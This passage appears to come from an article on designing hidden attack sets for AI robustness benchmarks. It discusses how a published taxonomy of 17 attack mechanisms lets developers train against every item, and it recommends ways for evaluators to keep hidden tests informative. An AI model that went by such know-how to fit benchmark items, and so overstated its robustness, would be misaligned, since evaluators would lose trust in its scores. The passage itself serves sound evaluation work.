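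Removing the disclosure didn't help when the hidden setting came from a short list of well-known standards, because a model could prepare for every item on it. Gallego concludes that a hidden test stays valid only if developers can neither see nor list what it might contain. The experiments used one type of chip and ran most combinations of model and task only once, so they don't justify applying the 30 percent figure to attacks on AI systems.

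Publishing a list of attack types probably weakens a benchmark, even when the attacks themselves are hidden. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, publishes the taxonomy from which it draws its hidden attacks. The taxonomy has only 17 mechanisms, so a developer could train against all of them, and a good score would then be weak evidence that the system resists new ones.

To limit this, an evaluator could first search the benchmark's own documentation for hints about the hidden items. New attacks should vary in ways that are hard to list in advance, such as the task the system is doing when attacked, and some should use methods outside the published categories. Gallego also recommends reporting why a system failed on hidden items as well as how often. The evaluator could sort successful attacks into rewordings of published attacks, known methods applied to new goals, and new methods. Even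 this short breakdown is feedback, so the evaluator should plan to replace the hidden attacks sooner.
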